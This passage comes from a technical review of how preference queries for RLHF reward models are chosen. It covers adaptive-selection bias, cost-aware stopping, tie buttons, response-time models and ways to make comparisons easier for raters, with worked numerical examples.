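On average, the program estimates the handle at 14 and the logo at 12. Both estimates are 2 points too high, which is a proportionally larger error for the logo because it is worth less.

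Hauser and Toubia found the same pattern in a simulation with ten features and 1,000 respondents. The estimates were 18% too high for the least valuable feature and about 11 or 12% too high for the most valuable ones. The bias disappeared when they kept the questions but drew new errors for the answers, which confirms that it arose because the original errors were linked to later questions.

A second bias appears when a program adapts its questions to each person and an analyst then pools the answers. Each person answers more questions about the features they value less. In another simulation, this made the pooled estimates 41% too low. An algorithm that selects queries based on everyone's combined answers and assigns them to raters at random should avoid this bias.

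The evidence is more reassuring for preference queries, which ask for a choice instead of a rating. Hauser and Toubia found no significant bias of this kind in an adaptive method for choices, and the method was 3% more statistically efficient than fixed questions. They tested only one such method, so others could still have the problem.

Liu (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argues that an analyst can ignore the adaptive selection by basing the analysis on the likelihood, the probability of all the observed data under each possible set of weights. The reasoning is easiest to see by splitting the contribution of each query into two parts:

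P(query | earlier data) × P(answer | query, weights).

The algorithm picks the query from data it already has, without knowing the true weights. The probability of picking that query is therefore the same for every possible set of weights, and it cancels when the analyst compares them. Hauser and Toubia's finding and Liu's argument can both be right, because Hauser and Toubia measured the average error over many simulated surveys, while Liu's argument concerns what to conclude from one set of answers.

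The argument holds only if the analyst keeps all the data that influenced the selection. Developers who discard early batches of labels, as Lambert says they often do, may therefore bring the bias back. The analyst also needs the right model of how raters choose. If raters guess or favour one position and the model leaves this out, its estimates can be wrong whether or not an algorithm selected the queries.

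## Choosing queries with the rater's effort in mind

An algorithm can take the rater's effort into account when it chooses a query by penalizing difficult queries, letting raters report a tie, or assuming that some pairs draw less reliable answers than others. Developers can also use answer times, aim for easier questions, or make responses easier to compare. Most of these methods have done well with simulated raters, but there is little evidence from human raters.

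| Method | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Cost term and stopping rule | Simulated raters |
| "About equal" button built into query selection | Simulated raters |
| Noise that depends on the pair | Simulated raters |
| Fewer comparisons through better pairing | Simulated raters |
| Answer times | Recorded human choices, with mixed results |
| Easier targets | Calculation |
| Highlighting differences | Randomised trial, with tables instead of text |
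| Splitting long responses, adding easy queries | Advice only |

### Putting a price on each query

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain, so the algorithm picks the query Q with the largest value of

I(Q) − c(Q),

where I(Q) is the mutual information and c(Q) is the cost. The cost could stand for the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the rater has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. When even the best query has a negative value, the algorithm stops asking.

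Information is measured in bits and effort in minutes, so the developer has to decide how many bits a minute of a rater's time is worth. Suppose it is 0.1. Early on, the trade-off tie between completeness and clarity offered 0.47 bits and the clear choice 0.07. If raters need three minutes for the trade-off and half a minute for the clear choice, the net values are 0.17 and 0.02, so the algorithm asks about the trade-off. Once the model had narrowed down the weights, the same queries offered only 0.028 and 0.003 bits, which makes both net values negative, so the session ends.

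A developer could use past answer times to predict how many minutes a query will take, based on the length of the responses and the number of points on which they differ. To account for errors, the developer could estimate a lapse rate for each kind of query from pairs with known answers, then recalculate the information. A lapse rate of 20% lowers the trade-off query's information from 0.47 bits to 0.29. Since I(Q) then already reflects the errors, subtracting them again as part of c(Q) would count them twice.

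The stopping rule looks only one query ahead, which Bıyık and colleagues proved is enough. Answers about the same preferences overlap, so on average a query adds no more information later than it would now. This means that when no single query is worth the rater's effort, a longer series of queries won't be worth it either.

The proof assumes that queries don't get easier for the rater. Raters often get faster or more consistent over their first few choices, and the rule could then stop too early. Growing fatigue is less of a problem for the decision to stop, because it makes later queries even less worthwhile.

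Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated users, once with the same cost for every query and once with a cost that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature. Both times, it stopped close to the best point. Their study with people used neither a cost term nor early stopping, so these tests don't show whether either cost matches the effort people feel.

The cost function that favours one-feature differences also overestimates the effort of some easy choices. It equals a constant, minus the largest absolute feature difference, plus the second largest. It therefore assigns a lower cost to (2, 0) than to the trade-off (2, −2), which fits Shubatt and Yang's evidence that trade-offs are hard. But it assigns (2, 2) the same cost as the trade-off, even though one response is better on both features, so the choice should be very easy. A better cost function would penalise only differences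 that point in opposite directions.

### An "about equal" button

Raters who can't see a difference could say so instead of guessing. Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the choice model with a minimum perceivable difference, δ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

When δ = 0, nobody presses the button and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. When δ = 1, raters press it 46% of the time when A and B are truly tied and 22% of the time when A is better by 2 units.

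The "about equal" button adds information when raters use it honestly. With δ at 1, the Fisher information about d rises from 0.25 to 0.29 when d is 0, and from 0.105 to 0.20 when d is 2. The gain is larger at d = 2 because forced answers nearly all go the same way, while the share of "about equal" answers still varies with how clear the choice is. Developers who discard the "about equal" answers lose this benefit, and at d = 2 the remaining answers carry only a third of the information. In the simulations, ignoring the "about equal" answers slowed learning in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth.

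A satisficer may press the button to avoid thinking, as with no-opinion options in surveys. If 20% of answers are careless presses, a model that doesn't allow for them estimates a difference of 2 as 1.42, the same error as if 20% of answers were coin flips.

If the developer can estimate how many presses are careless, the button loses less information than a forced choice, because careless presses all fall in one category while coin flips add noise to the votes for both responses. At a tie, an average answer carries 0.23 units of information with 20% careless presses and 0.16 with 20% coin flips. The share of careless answers could rise to 44% before the button did worse than a forced choice with 20% coin flips.

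That is a wide margin, but it depends on knowing the careless share. Satisficers will probably press the button most often on difficult queries, and the model may then treat a hard trade-off as a pair of equally good responses. Non-attitudes, like those Ghafouri and colleagues identified in RLHF ratings, create the same problem. Developers could offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge", and ask for a short reason with each so that neither is the quickest answer.

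The simulated users never pressed the button out of laziness. They made fewer wrong choices when they had it, and the algorithm learned faster, even when δ varied between users and the algorithm didn't know its value. The 27 people in the user study had to choose one of the two movements every time.

### When pairs are too close or too far apart

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, change the choice model so that some pairs produce noisier answers. They represent each option as a point in space and each rater as another point, the rater's ideal. The rater prefers the closer option, but judges distant options less precisely. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances from the ideal to A and B, then

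log-odds of picking A = (D_B − D_A) / (σ√(D_A² + D_B²)),

where σ sets the overall amount of noise.

On a tone scale where negative numbers are formal and positive numbers are casual, a rater's ideal might be 1. With σ at 0.5, this rater picks the better response 63% of the time when the two are at 0.1 and −0.1, 88% of the time at 1 and −1, and 63% of the time at 10 and −10. The responses at 10 and −10 are both so far from what the rater wants that neither is clearly better. The usual model, which assumes constant noise, would treat this pair as the easiest of the three, so an algorithm that relies on it keeps choosing pairs that are further apart.

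However, the formula doesn't quite match its description. It depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so a pair can be extremely far apart and still count as easy if one response is at the rater's ideal. Very close pairs can also count as easy. In the earlier robot example, under the formula, a person whose favourite speed is 5.05 metres per second would pick 5.1 over 4.9 about 85% of the time, although people can't tell those movements apart. This matters because the algorithm proposes closer pairs as its estimate improves. Adding a minimum perceivable difference like δ would address the problem.

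This part of the model hasn't been tested on people. Nadagouda and colleagues used simulated raters, the recorded choices of three people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and a computer program that judged how well a simulated robot followed a path. The program's choices became less certain only when two robots performed similarly, not when their performances were far apart. The Reddit tests compared ways of searching for a good pair. A shortcut predicted people's preferences about as well as a full search and took much less computing time, but this doesn't show that the new noise formula describes people better than the old one.

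### Workload as a number of comparisons

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, aim to reduce human workload, which they measure by counting comparisons. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments. It pairs items at random in the first round, then uses the results to choose the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins. It stops when no informative pairs remain.

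In simulations with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The simulated raters could declare ties, which they did a third of the time when two items had the same value.

The method selects near-ties and treats each one as no more work than an obvious choice. With a sevenfold saving, near-ties would have to take seven times as long as random pairs to cancel the gain in rater time, which seems unlikely. But the saving may be smaller in practice. The simulation estimated a separate score for each item, while a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos don't offer their method as a replacement for active learning in that setting. Raters also have to wait between rounds while the program computes the next pairs.

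### What a slow answer can reveal

Developers can record answer times with almost no extra effort. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses them to estimate how strong a preference is. The method relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. The decision takes longer when the options are nearly equal in value, because the evidence shifts back and forth between them instead of quickly favouring one.

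The model predicts the same choices as Bradley-Terry, and it also predicts how long they take. The times below exclude reading.

| Difference in value | Picks the better response | Average decision time (tie = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 92 |
| 2 | 88% | 76 |
| 4 | 98% | 48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25 |

As the difference between two options grows from 4 to 8, raters' choices hardly change but their answer time halves, whereas from 0 to 1 the choices change a lot and the time barely changes. Answer times therefore add the most information on clear choices, where votes carry little, and almost none on near-ties.

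This weakens the case for near-ties, because a developer who records times can learn more from easy queries. To combine the two kinds of data, count each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B, and measure time in units of the average decision at a true tie. Then

d = 2 × (average choice) / (average time).

If every rater picks A on two pairs but takes twice as long over one of them, the preference on the slower pair is half as strong.

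Li and colleagues fitted the model to people in three existing datasets, then simulated how those people would answer new queries within a fixed amount of time. Using both choices and answer times identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone. The method that looked for near-ties and ignored answer times did worst, partly because near-ties took longer to answer and partly because the algorithm couldn't reliably find them before it had learned the person's preferences.

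Later methods relax some of the assumptions. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a training method that tolerates small errors in predicted answer times, because halving an error cuts its effect on the reward model to roughly a quarter. The method outperformed training on choices alone, both on synthetic data and on partly simulated data about preferences between images.

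Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to handle disagreement among anonymous raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 4. A gets 54% of the votes, although B is better by 0.4 units on average. B's supporters should decide faster, and their shorter times indicate their stronger preference. The method recovered average preferences in synthetic data and in an existing dataset of choices between payments at different dates. It assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence to decide. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to people with previously unseen preferences.

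### Why a fast guess misleads

Raters who guess answer quickly, and the drift-diffusion model treats speed as a sign of strong preference. In the method of Echenique and colleagues, a click made in a twentieth of the time raters usually take when two options are tied counts as a preference difference of about 38 units, although a difference of 8 is enough to make the choice almost unanimous. Random guesses in opposite directions cancel on average but add a great deal of noise. The method also uses the fastest answers to estimate how much evidence raters require before choosing, and those are the answers guessers are most likely to produce.

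Averaging many answers to the same pair gives some protection against careless answers when a model uses both choices and response times. If 20% of answers are very fast random guesses, the average choice and the average time both fall by about a fifth, so their ratio hardly changes. The model then estimates a true difference of 2 as 1.97, while a model that uses only choices estimates 1.42. But if those 20% quickly pick the longer response, using response times makes the error slightly worse. At a true tie, the model overrates the longer response by 0.49 units with response times and 0.41 without them. Most RLHF datasets also have too few answers per pair for this averaging.

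Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time will tell*, point out that some response times may come only from noise and give no information about value. Li and colleagues warn that crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers. When texts are long, minutes of reading could hide a difference of a few seconds in decision time.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to avoid such problems by comparing each rater's response times only with that rater's other times. Their method ranks the answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to the comparisons answered faster. With simulated raters, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model.

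The method failed with real raters on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 crowd workers, where answer times were not a useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that asking raters to also explain their choices and say how strong each preference was may have obscured the relationship. Guessing could also have obscured it.

Using agreement between raters worked better, raising the reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 3 percentage points and matching ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four labels per pair, so a developer who normally buys one would have to buy 2.8 times as many labels to match ordinary training. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

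For now, developers have better reason to use answer times to estimate the effort a query takes than to estimate the strength of a preference. A quick guess distorts both estimates, but making a query seem easier than it is does less harm than recording what can be a strong preference for the wrong response.

### Aiming for easier questions

Designers of adaptive tests face a similar choice. In these tests, a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. In the simplest models of testing, a question is most informative when the person has a 50% chance of getting it right, but designers can aim for 70% so that people don't feel they are failing. Each question then provides 84% of the maximum information, the same as a 70/30 preference query. Matching the precision of 20 questions aimed at 50% would take 24 questions aimed at 70%. With only 20, the standard error would be about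 9% larger.

For preference queries, the easier target is the better choice if raters answer at least 16% faster, or if they answer near-ties at random about 8% of the time and never do so on the easier queries. Any benefit for motivation may be smaller than in a test, because someone who fails half of an exam may get discouraged, but a rater who picks between two good responses usually never learns whether the choice was right.

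Developers would also need to select queries by how sure the rater is likely to be, averaged over the possible weights, rather than by the model's predicted probability of an answer. Early on, the model predicted an even split on the trade-off tie, although a rater with either of the candidate weights would have had a clear preference. An algorithm that looked for predictions of 70% would reject this query, even though it is informative and, by the formula, fairly easy.

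### Making the same query easier

Developers can sometimes make a query easier without choosing a different one. Highlighting the differences between options made people more consistent in the Dutch health survey, but those options were short tables. Software can easily mark the changes between a response and an edited version of it, but it would highlight almost everything in two responses that a model wrote separately. An AI system could summarise the important differences instead, but raters might overlook whatever the summary left out, and the system's biases would enter the human labels.

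Splitting long responses into sections would let raters judge one passage at a time. The total amount of reading stays the same, but the developer can lose information about which response is better overall. Suppose a response's value is the sum of the values of its three sections, and response A is better than response B by 0.5 units on each. One comparison of the full responses gives 0.149 units of information about the total difference of 1.5, while three separate comparisons together give only 0.078, because the errors in the three estimates add up. Raters would have to be about 40% more consistent on the short passages to make up for this. They would also miss problems that appear only in the whole text, such as a conclusion that contradicts the introduction.

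Mixing in easy queries might give raters a rest, and it helps developers detect guessing. If one query in five is so easy that it reveals nothing about preferences, the other four must each become 25% more informative to compensate. For near-ties, this would require the lapse rate to fall from 20% to about 11%. A developer who already uses easy queries as attention checks gives up this information anyway, and could spread them through the hardest part of the session without losing any more.
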